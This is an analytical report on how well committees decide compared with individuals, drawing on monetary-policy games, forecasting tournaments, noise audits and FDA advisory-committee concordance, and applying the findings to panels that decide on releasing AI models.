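Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four or eight. Groups averaged 86.6 points and individuals 81.1, a wider gap than at Princeton. Practice accounts for part of the gap. Students averaged about 77 when they first played alone and about 85 when they did so again after the group rounds, less than two points below the groups. The later scores may be high because the students had learned from each other, so the true advantage of deciding together is probably between two and nine points. Groups of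 eight scored only 1.3 points higher than groups of four, after adjusting for the members' ability.

In about half of the Berkeley groups, the student with the best individual score became the leader. The leader reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. These groups did no better than the others, and the members' average skill predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did. Blinder and Morgan warn against reading too much into this, because their leaders had little authority and only 90 minutes to earn respect. The leaders could not overrule their groups, whereas the chief executive of OpenAI can overrule the SAG.

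The experiment comes close to testing an official chosen in advance. Playing alone, the leaders had outscored their colleagues by 10.8 points on average, which put them roughly level with their groups' later scores. Some of that lead was luck, since the correlation between students' scores in the first and last rounds of solo play was only 0.45. But the groups had the benefit of practice. The experiment can't settle whether the leaders alone would have matched their groups, because they did not play alone at the same stage as the groups.

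The largest gap between groups and individuals comes from a Bank of England study, *Committees Versus Individuals*. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) had 170 London School of Economics students play a similar game in 34 committees of five. Each member entered an interest rate, and the computer applied the median. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, while a near-optimal rule based on full information about the economy scored 85.

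A few individuals scored far below zero, which lowered the individual average. A median vote neutralises such players. But the committees also scored 12.9 points more than their median members managed alone in the final rounds, so removing bad votes was only part of the benefit. Lombardelli and colleagues think that members learned by watching how the others voted. Committees that could discuss the decision did no better than those that could only see each other's votes. They averaged 67 and 69 respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

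The best individual in each committee averaged 65 over all the solo rounds, three points below the committees, and the difference was barely significant. When Lombardelli and colleagues judged members by the final rounds alone, after everyone had practised, the committees beat the second-best member but not the best. The researchers still favour committees because it is hard to know beforehand who the best person will be. That is a reasonable conclusion for a central bank that has no scores to go by, but it is weaker for an organisation that has tested its candidates.

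All these players were students with the same goal, which the experimenters had defined with a formula. The members of a release panel may disagree about how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one, and none of the experiments included that kind of disagreement.

### Answers that a group can check

On some problems, a group can regularly beat its best member. In Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and colleagues' *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), the letters A to J each stood for a different number. Players proposed sums in letters, received the answers in letters, and tried to work out the code in as few trials as possible. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Jarrett's *Three-person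 groups best for problem-solving* (2006) adds that the experiment had 760 participants and that pairs did no better than the better of two people working alone. Wiley and Jensen's *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on similar number puzzles.

These puzzles suit groups because a member who finds the answer can prove it to the rest. Without proof, the others may not recognise who is right.

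*The Task Space* tested how far the result applies to other tasks. In its experiment, 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best individual on only five. Depending on the task and its difficulty, their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

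The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had an answer that people could show to be correct. Difficulty had no consistent effect. The groups' advantage over an average individual grew with harder versions of a puzzle about assigning students to rooms, but shrank with harder versions of a whack-a-mole game. Most experiments on groups use a single task, so a researcher using only the room puzzle would have reached the opposite conclusion about difficulty from one using only the whack-a-mole game.

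A release decision includes questions of both kinds. A reviewer who claims that a jailbreak defeats the safeguards can run it in front of the others, but nobody can demonstrate in a meeting whether millions of users will find a worse one within a year. If the pattern in these experiments holds for release panels, a panel could outdo its best member on the first question but would probably outdo only its average member on the second. However, the participants did short online tasks, none of which was much like assessing a catastrophic risk.

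### Picking the best forecasters in advance

Forecasting tournaments give better evidence on people chosen beforehand, because they run for years and every forecaster builds up a record. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament on world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year the teams were 23% more accurate than people forecasting alone.

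After each year, the project picked out the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, compared with the 2% or so expected if the rankings had been pure luck. It is therefore possible to identify unusually good judges in advance, given enough questions whose answers are soon known. An executive who decides on five or six models a year, and rarely learns whether holding one back was necessary, will never build up a long enough record from releases alone to show whether they are a good judge.

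The project got its best results by averaging people's forecasts, with more weight on those with good records, and then moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. This last step works because, if several people with different evidence each put the chance of an event at 70%, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. A release panel whose members have all read the same report should not make this adjustment.

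Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2014) compared ways of using people's track records across 90 sets of past judgments. Relying on the person with the best record worked well in some settings and badly in others, as did averaging everyone's judgments. Averaging the judgments of the five people with the best records was accurate in almost all settings. A company that tests its reviewers would therefore do better to average the judgments of its top five than to rely on its best reviewer alone, unless that person is far ahead of the rest.

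### Noise in one person's judgment and in a panel's

An official may have good judgment on average and still be inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of this. Much of it comes from noise audits, in which many professionals judge the same cases separately. An audit can be done without knowing the correct answers, because it measures only how much the judgments differ.

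At one insurance company, executives expected that two underwriters pricing the same policy would differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as when one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants, and they all agreed on whether to impose prison in only three cases. The average prison term was seven years, but two judges chosen at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. When the same software developers estimated on two different days how long a task would take, their own estimates differed by 71% on average.

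If one chief executive makes every release decision, most of this scatter is hidden, because nobody sees what another person would have decided. Her leniency or severity becomes the company's bias, which may change abruptly when someone else takes the job.

Panels are noisy as well. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 grant applications using the procedure of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had to distinguish among good proposals. They would probably have agreed more if some of the proposals had been bad.

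Individuals gave those scores before any meeting. In a related study, Pier and colleagues (2017) convened four mock grant panels and found that discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but moved the panels further apart. An applicant who saw only one panel's final scores would have seen experts agreeing, and might not have guessed that another panel had agreed on a different score.

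The organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, ran a similar check in 2014. They sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

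These studies don't imply that a lone reviewer would be more consistent than a panel. Averaging three independent judgments removes only about 42% of their noise, so a small panel of very noisy people remains noisy. But the studies do undermine the idea that a verdict settles a question just because a panel reached it. A company could measure how much its verdicts depend on who is on the panel by occasionally sending the same reports to two panels, as the conference did.

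### How well experts have judged AI's abilities

Experts have mostly erred in the same direction about the speed of AI progress. Noise would matter less if their errors cancelled out. The best evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022 the nonprofit brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants discussed the questions in teams, tried to persuade each other and could revise their forecasts.

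By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. Specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. However, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, whereas the median specialist had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

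Combining the forecasts did not correct this, since these medians were already combined judgments. Choosing people by their records did not help either. The superforecasters had earned their reputation forecasting world politics, and their Olympiad forecasts were less accurate than the specialists'. A company that picks its official for good judgment in another field may be similarly disappointed.

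The institute's 2025 study of biological risk came closer to the question a release panel faces. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in a given year. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. The specialists also thought that safeguards on models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back to about 0.4%.

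Given what models could already do, the specialists' own estimate of the risk was 1.5%, though nobody can check whether that was right. Anyone who relied on their forecast of when models would reach that ability would have planned for a risk of only 0.3%. This suggests a different division of work, in which experts estimate how dangerous a certain level of ability would be and tests establish whether a model has reached it.

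More recent forecasts may also have been too low. Since 2025 the institute has surveyed computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, in a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question is about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Expertise made little difference on this question, since the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3.

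In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. If a government relied on one of these experts, its view of AI would depend heavily on which one it chose. Averaging the experts' forecasts would reduce that dependence.

An expert who misjudges the pace of AI progress could also misjudge the danger by a factor of about 12. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

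A release panel has an easier task in one respect, because it judges a model that people have already built and tested. But it still has to guess what users will get the model to do that the testers did not. If experts guess low here too, the panel will release models it should have withheld.

No study has compared panels with single officials on real decisions about releasing AI models. The nearest evidence comes from students managing imaginary economies and volunteers predicting elections and wars. There may soon be more decisions to study, some of them possibly public. The median expert in the institute's survey gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A company could run its own test now, using the reports on a model it released a year ago. It could give them to several panels and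 several individual executives who had not seen them, and ask each for a decision and for predictions about what users would later find. The company could then compare how consistently panels and individuals decided, and check their predictions against a year of actual use.

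## How often the FDA follows its advisory committees

Concordance, the usual measure of how far the FDA follows its committees, is how often the agency's decision matches the panel's vote. A match does not show that the panel or the agency was right, or that the vote influenced the decision.

### What counts as a match

A committee can vote for or against a new drug, and the FDA can approve it or not. Let *a* be the number of drugs that the committee favoured and the FDA approved, and *d* the number that the committee opposed and the FDA did not approve. These are the matches. Let *b* be the number that the committee favoured but the FDA did not approve, and *c* the number that the committee opposed but the FDA approved. Concordance is then

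(*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

How often the FDA appears to follow its committees depends on how researchers choose and classify the votes. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reported that only 404 of the 759 committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 involved voting questions. At some meetings, members vote separately on whether a drug works, whether it is safe and whether the FDA should approve it, so researchers who use one vote per meeting have to choose among them. They then count a 12 to 8 majority the same as a unanimous one and leave out any doubts that members expressed.

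The match rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the FDA's actions matched 75 of 88 committee votes, or 85%, counting three ties as mismatches. Excluding the ties would have raised the figure to 88%.

Researchers must also decide how long to wait for the FDA to act. When the agency declines to approve a drug, the company can often collect more data and try again. If a committee favours a drug and the FDA approves it 14 months later, the decision counts as a mismatch in a study that stops after a year but as a match in a longer one. After an unfavourable vote, a longer wait can turn a match into a mismatch if the FDA later approves the drug. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng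 and colleagues, 2023) describes a committee that voted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until more trial results were in. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. In a long enough study, that approval counts as a mismatch even though the agency did what the committee asked.

### What the studies found

The consulting firm McKinsey published one of the earlier counts, *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues. It started from 543 drug meetings but used only the 63 at which a committee voted directly on approving a new drug. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered medical devices as well as drugs. Daval and colleagues reviewed 409 meetings of drug committees and could compare 298 votes with the FDA's action.

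| Study | Period | Votes compared | Cut-off for the FDA's action | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 63 | None stated | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | One year after the vote | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | One year after the vote | 85% |

Audrey Zhang told BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* she had often heard that the FDA follows its committees more than 90% of the time. Her team found a much lower rate, partly because of votes on safety, such as whether the FDA should add a warning to a product already on sale. The agency went against the committee in 13 of 27 such votes, in 12 of them by not taking the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues found that it went against the committee in only 3 of 26 safety votes, perhaps because they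 allowed more time for it to act.

Even without the safety votes, concordance in the study by Zhang and colleagues would be only 80%. The devices may explain some of the remaining gap. Daval and colleagues were also more likely to find a match, because they counted a committee as favourable if it backed a drug for any use and could not systematically check whether the FDA had approved the same use.

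Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a divided committee than a united one. Officials would do this if they used the votes sensibly, because a vote of seven to six is weak evidence about whether a drug is safe and effective. But the same pattern would appear if they ignored the votes, since evidence that divides a committee is probably hard for officials to interpret too. Most votes are not close, which helps to keep the overall rate of agreement between the FDA and its committees high. Between a third and two thirds of the members favoured approval in only 8 of the 63 cases that Ma and colleagues examined.

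### After a yes and after a no

How often the FDA follows its committees differs greatly between favourable and unfavourable votes, which the overall figure doesn't show. The table gives the counts that Daval and colleagues reported for new drugs, a year after each vote and in November 2022. The later counts leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.

| Committee's vote | When checked | Approved | Not approved | Concordance |
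|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | After one year | 127 | 22 | 85% |
| Against approval | After one year | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| For approval | November 2022 | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval | November 2022 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

The FDA's decisions matched the committees' votes 86% of the time after a year and 88% of the time by November 2022. This overall rate hardly changed, although agreement with favourable votes rose a lot and agreement with unfavourable votes fell a lot. It is an average weighted towards favourable votes, which made up 147 of the 207 votes in the later count. Almost all drugs with favourable votes were eventually approved, as were about a third of those with unfavourable votes. The gap between the two rates of agreement was smaller for new uses of drugs already on sale, where the FDA followed 33 of 36 favourable votes and 18 of 21 unfavourable ones.

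Because most votes are favourable and the FDA approves most drugs, its decisions would often match the votes by chance. If the agency had approved every drug, it would have matched 71% of the votes. If it had approved 78% of drugs, as it actually did, but chosen them without regard to the votes, it would have matched about 62%. The actual rate of 88% is well above both figures, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the 88% alone.

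Studies also appear to conflict over whether the FDA is stricter than its committees because they count approvals at different times after the vote. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was more restrictive in 75% of disagreements. In that study, according to Brennan, it held back 48 new products that a committee had favoured and cleared only 8 that a committee had opposed. Daval and colleagues found the opposite, with 20 approvals after an unfavourable vote and only 5 drugs left unapproved after a favourable one. But a year after the vote, they counted only 8 such approvals and 22 drugs still unapproved, which fits the earlier study. Of the 48 products held back in the earlier study, 29 later won approval. The FDA seems slower than its committees to favour approving a drug, but more willing in the end.

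Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, thought the FDA appeared to be looking for reasons to approve drugs. In a commentary summarised by Craven (2023) in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, she considered this acceptable if it reflects what the public wants and worrying if it reflects the influence of drug companies. A more innocent explanation is that officials may have had evidence the committee never saw. Approved drugs with a favourable vote waited a median of 74 days, compared with 700 days for those with an unfavourable vote. At most 8 of the 20 approvals that went against a vote came within a year, so there may have been new evidence in many of the others.

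The FDA could have shown the new evidence to the committee and asked again, but it rarely did. It held a second vote on six drugs after an unfavourable first one, and each time the committee changed its mind and the FDA approved the drug.

### Agreement without influence

Even 97% agreement between the FDA and its committees would not prove that officials follow the committees' advice. Before a meeting, FDA staff review the company's application and choose the questions for the committee. Committee members and senior officials then read much the same staff analysis. Suppose that members agree with the staff's briefing on 90% of drugs and officials agree with it on 95%, and that neither group is influenced by the other. If their disagreements with the briefing are independent, the two groups will still agree on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of drugs.

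The FDA also decides which drugs a committee sees. *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes this discretion as complete, but according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the law requires the agency to refer any drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain in writing why it did not. The FDA would agree with its committees more often if it referred only easy cases, and probably less often if it referred only hard ones. Ma and colleagues doubted that the FDA was screening out the clear cases, because committees favoured about the same share of drugs as the agency approved, roughly 75%. But two sets of drugs can have the same approval rate even if one is much harder to judge.

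The FDA chooses which drug a committee considers and also words the question it votes on. A member who thinks the evidence is promising but incomplete might vote yes if asked whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and also vote yes if asked whether to delay approval until a trial has finished. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied substantially between votes on the same kind of decision, though they did not measure its effect. The FDA can also influence who votes. Half of the members in the study by Chaudhry and colleagues were temporary. The majority vote of the temporary members matched the FDA's decision in 88% of cases, compared with 81% for the permanent members, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

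Officials can often guess how a committee would vote. If they expect it to oppose a drug, they may ask the company for another trial and never call the meeting. The committee has then influenced the decision without voting, and studies that compare votes with decisions won't count that influence. Officials may also avoid a vote they expect to lose. A few months after its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, the FDA authorised that dose without reconvening the committee. In other cases, officials may call a meeting after they have already decided, because a supportive vote would help persuade the public.

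To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know what officials intended to do before the vote. An AI company could easily collect this information by having its chief executive write down a provisional decision before seeing the safety group's recommendation. The company could later count how often the recommendation changed the decision.

High agreement may even mean that a committee adds little. If the committee and the officials are each wrong about 10% of drugs and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of drugs, and many of the disagreements will alert the officials to a mistake. If they are always wrong about the same drugs, they will agree every time, and the officials will be wrong as often as they would be without a committee.

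### Fewer drugs reach a committee

The share of newly approved drugs that the FDA had referred to advisory committees rose before falling to 6% in 2021. Ma and colleagues put the share at 33% for 2001 to 2005 and 41% for 2006 to 2010. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reported a peak of 59% in 2011, citing an earlier study by Daval and colleagues. From 2010 to 2021, committees reviewed 114 of the 482 drugs that the FDA approved.

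Daval and colleagues could not establish why the FDA held fewer meetings. They suggested that it had become more selective, that meetings take a lot of work, or that it was relying more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. The pandemic may have contributed, but the agency could hold meetings online. Concordance stayed fairly steady as the number of meetings fell, so it did not reflect the larger change, which was that by 2021 officials were approving 94% of new drugs without a committee's vote.

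In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, proposed going further by having committees advise on general questions, such as how to measure whether drugs for a certain disease are effective, instead of on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*) that meetings on individual drugs took too much work and were redundant, because the FDA had begun to publish the letters in which it explains to companies why it rejected their products. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, replied that a letter explains a decision afterwards, whereas a meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides.

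Tidmarsh's proposal did not become a lasting rule. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that he appeared to retract it and that he resigned in early November. Jefferies, an investment bank, counted only seven meetings that year, all before the end of the summer. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024. This is weak evidence that the FDA became more likely to disagree with its committees, because if the true rate of disagreement were still 16%, three or more mismatches in seven votes would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

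Committees were voting on individual products again by July 2026. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that one committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that later that month another committee voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and 10 to 3 in favour of a melanoma treatment that the agency had already rejected twice. On September 30, FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its process and announced a nationwide search for new members. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA seemed to have stopped publishing its rejection letters, Tidmarsh's substitute for committee meetings.

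### A council of the agency's own officials

For some drugs the FDA also created a Review Council, made up mainly of its own senior staff. The council discusses each application under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program shortly before the decision is due. Under the program, announced in June 2025, the FDA promises a company a decision within one or two months, instead of six or more, if its drug serves a national priority such as affordability or domestic manufacturing.

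FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026) describes how the council reviews a drug. The staff who reviewed the drug first give the council a preliminary recommendation. The council then votes by simple majority. Its members include the principal deputy commissioner, the chief medical officer and the directors of the drug and biologics centres. The commissioner chairs the discussion but does not vote on whether the drug merits approval. The director of the centre responsible for the drug considers the staff's and the council's recommendations and makes a third, with written reasons.

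None of the three recommendations is binding. According to FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a presentation to staff, the head of the office or division that reviewed the drug should normally sign the final decision, although more senior managers can override it. The presentation also lists four answers council members can give when they vote on the balance of benefits and risks: favourable, uncertain, unfavourable or unable to determine. These let members express more doubt than a yes or no would. But the procedure has a rule only for ties, and with four possible answers a vote could easily end without a majority for any of them.

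The council is much less independent of the agency than an outside committee. CSPI (2026) objected that many council members report directly to the commissioner, who moderates their discussion. The centre director votes on the council, breaks any tie, and then weighs the council's recommendation as advice. Agreement between the council and the director would therefore be even weaker evidence of influence than agreement between the FDA and an outside committee. However, the FDA must record the staff's view, the council's vote and the director's recommendation separately. If it published all three, researchers could see how often the council led the director to depart from the staff's view.

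The FDA's priority voucher programme may not provide many cases to study. The agency's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists nine approvals between December 2025 and July 2026, and no new vouchers after April 2026. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, resigned in May. In November, The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was phasing the programme out. The health department says the pilot is still running, according to McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026), which counted 22 vouchers in all.

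The FDA's leadership has since changed again. On December 1, Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner would replace Kyle Diamantas, who had run the agency since May and whose resignation took effect on December 4. The FDA began recruiting committee members under Diamantas, and Brenner can decide how often the agency consults them.

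## Whether the advisers or the officials proved right

Researchers have counted the disagreements between the FDA and its advisory committees with some care, but they know much less about which side later evidence supported. This section therefore relies mostly on cases of individual drugs.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality is how well someone decided, given what they knew or could have found out at the time. A good decision rests on the available evidence, reasonable probabilities and careful thought about how bad each error would be. The outcome also depends on luck. If an official approves ten drugs that each have a 70% chance of working, about three will fail on average, even if the official judged every drug correctly.

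An official can reasonably approve even a drug that probably doesn't work. Suppose the official puts the chance that it works at 35%. Approval has the lower expected loss if denying patients a working drug is more than about 1.9 times as bad as selling them a useless one. Committee members who also gave the drug a 35% chance, but thought the two errors equally bad, would vote against it. If the drug then failed, the committee would seem to have been right and the official wrong, although they had made the same prediction.

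### The drugs that nobody sees

Once a drug is on sale, doctors report side effects and companies run further trials, but after a rejection, new evidence often stops coming in. Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* cites former FDA official Peter Lurie, who said outsiders might not know that a company had applied for approval, let alone why the FDA had refused, unless the company disclosed it or the drug went to a committee.

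Researchers can check whether an official was right to approve a drug against a committee's advice, but they can rarely check whether an official was right to reject a drug that the committee favoured. Even if the FDA later approves the drug, the rejection may still have been right, because the company may have come back with better data.

A mistaken rejection sometimes comes to light because researchers keep studying the drug. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) describes gemtuzumab ozogamicin, which the FDA approved for a type of leukaemia in 2000. Pfizer agreed to withdraw it in 2010, after a trial found no benefit and some patients died from its toxicity. Two later trials used a different dosing schedule and found that patients lived longer, and in 2017 the FDA approved a lower dose. If research had ended in 2010, the withdrawal would look like the right decision.

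### Ten drugs approved after an unfavourable vote

The most nearly complete list comes from a 2022 study by Daval and two colleagues. According to Craven (2022), they found ten new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 despite a negative advisory committee vote. The team's 2023 study, which started from committee votes instead of approvals, counted 20. In the 2022 list, the committees had objected most often to the evidence on safety and effectiveness. In three cases they doubted a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. One of the ten, the sexual-desire drug flibanserin, is a doubtful example because Daval and colleagues also record a second, favourable vote before its approval.

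The 2022 study lists the drugs but does not report what happened to them afterward. Six had accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint while running a trial to confirm the benefit. Their later histories are mixed.

The strongest case for the officials is selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma that the FDA approved against its advisory committee's advice. As Brennan reported in 2019, the committee voted 8 to 5 against accelerated approval, and one critic pointed out that 8.9% of patients in the trial had fatal adverse events attributed to the drug. The committee wanted to wait for a larger trial. The results of that trial came in 2020, and patients who took selinexor with standard treatment went a median of 13.9 months before their cancer worsened, compared with 9.5 months for the others. This supports the officials' decision only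 in part, because these patients had received fewer earlier treatments than those for whom the FDA first approved the drug.

Omacetaxine, for a form of leukaemia, also later won full approval. Both sides could claim to have been right about the ovarian cancer drug olaparib. The committee had wanted to see the results of a trial, and that trial succeeded in 2017, but the FDA had first approved the drug for a different group, women who had already had at least three rounds of chemotherapy. In 2022 the manufacturer withdrew that use because another trial suggested that such women might die sooner on olaparib than on chemotherapy. Panobinostat and aducanumab left the market before their makers had finished the required trials. The sixth drug, eteplirsen, is still unconfirmed.

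A later safety warning would be a poor way to decide who was right, because warnings are so common. Of 222 drugs in a study that AARP reported, 71 had a safety event after approval, though the companies withdrew only three. Disputed drugs may even receive fewer warnings. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 drugs approved between 2011 and 2015. The FDA later took a safety action on 38.1% of the drugs over which its staff had disagreed, and on 62.1% of the rest. The disputed drugs had more often carried a boxed warning from the start, so the disagreement may have revealed the dangers early. Fewer people may also have taken those drugs, which would have left less chance to discover a problem.

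The advisers and officials may also have been answering different questions. Ayon Verduzco and Yeboah (2020), in *Disagreements Between FDA and its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC)*, found six cases in which the FDA went against its cancer committee. Officials stressed precedent and the value of giving patients a new kind of treatment when they were more lenient than the committee, and faults in the trials when they were stricter. Later data can show whether a trial's results were misleading, but not how much a new treatment option is worth to a dying patient.

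### Bevacizumab

In December 2007 a committee voted 5 to 4 against FDA approval of bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, because it was not persuaded that the benefits outweighed the risks (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015, *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*). The drug was already on sale for other cancers. The FDA granted accelerated approval anyway in February 2008, relying on one trial, E2100, and on two more already under way. The table shows what bevacizumab added to chemotherapy in each trial. The last column compares death rates. A figure below 1 favours bevacizumab, and a range that includes 1 means the difference could be due to chance.

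| Trial | Women | Extra months before the cancer progressed (median) | Relative death rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | 722 | 5.5 | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO | 736 | 0.9 | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |

The delay in progression was shorter in every later comparison, and women did not clearly live longer in any of them. Across the three trials, 37% of women on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse event, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. The committee voted to revoke the approval by 12 to 1 in July 2010 and by 6 to 0 in June 2011, after a public hearing. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, withdrew the approval that November. *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) reports her finding that the new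 trials had not verified the benefit seen in the first.

The advisers who formed the one-vote majority in 2007 had therefore read the evidence better than the officials. In the officials' defence, they had made the approval conditional, the trials did produce results, and the agency reversed its decision. But the reversal took three years and nine months, and by the end of 2010 about 17,000 women were taking the drug.

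Experts continued to disagree even then. A panel that writes treatment guidelines for a network of US cancer centres voted 24 to 0, with one abstention, to keep recommending bevacizumab because it delayed progression. Two expert panels had looked at much the same trials and reached opposite, nearly unanimous conclusions. Nine of the 27 members of the guideline panel had financial support from the manufacturer, which may have influenced the vote. The panels may also have honestly disagreed about how much a delay in progression matters to a woman who will not live longer.

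Hamburg's procedure was unusually careful. She communicated with the FDA's drug centre about the case only through the formal record of the hearing, as she did with the manufacturer, though Herder points out that the rules did not require this separation. She wrote that she hadn't known how she would decide until she had reviewed the record. The process was so bruising that one official remembered it as "Armageddon". In its first 25 years, the accelerated approval programme covered 93 uses of cancer drugs, only five of which were withdrawn. An official who approves a doubtful drug on the assumption that the agency can reverse the decision later is probably too optimistic.

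### Eteplirsen

Eteplirsen is a drug for about 13% of patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This fatal inherited disease mostly affects boys, and their muscles waste because they lack a protein called dystrophin. The main study had 12 patients. *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* (Brennan, 2016) reports that the panel voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. BioWorld gives the second vote as 8 to 5, but adds that one member had meant to vote in favour, which accounts for the difference. The consumer representative and the two patient representatives cast three of the six votes for accelerated approval. The other ten members opposed it by 7 to 3.

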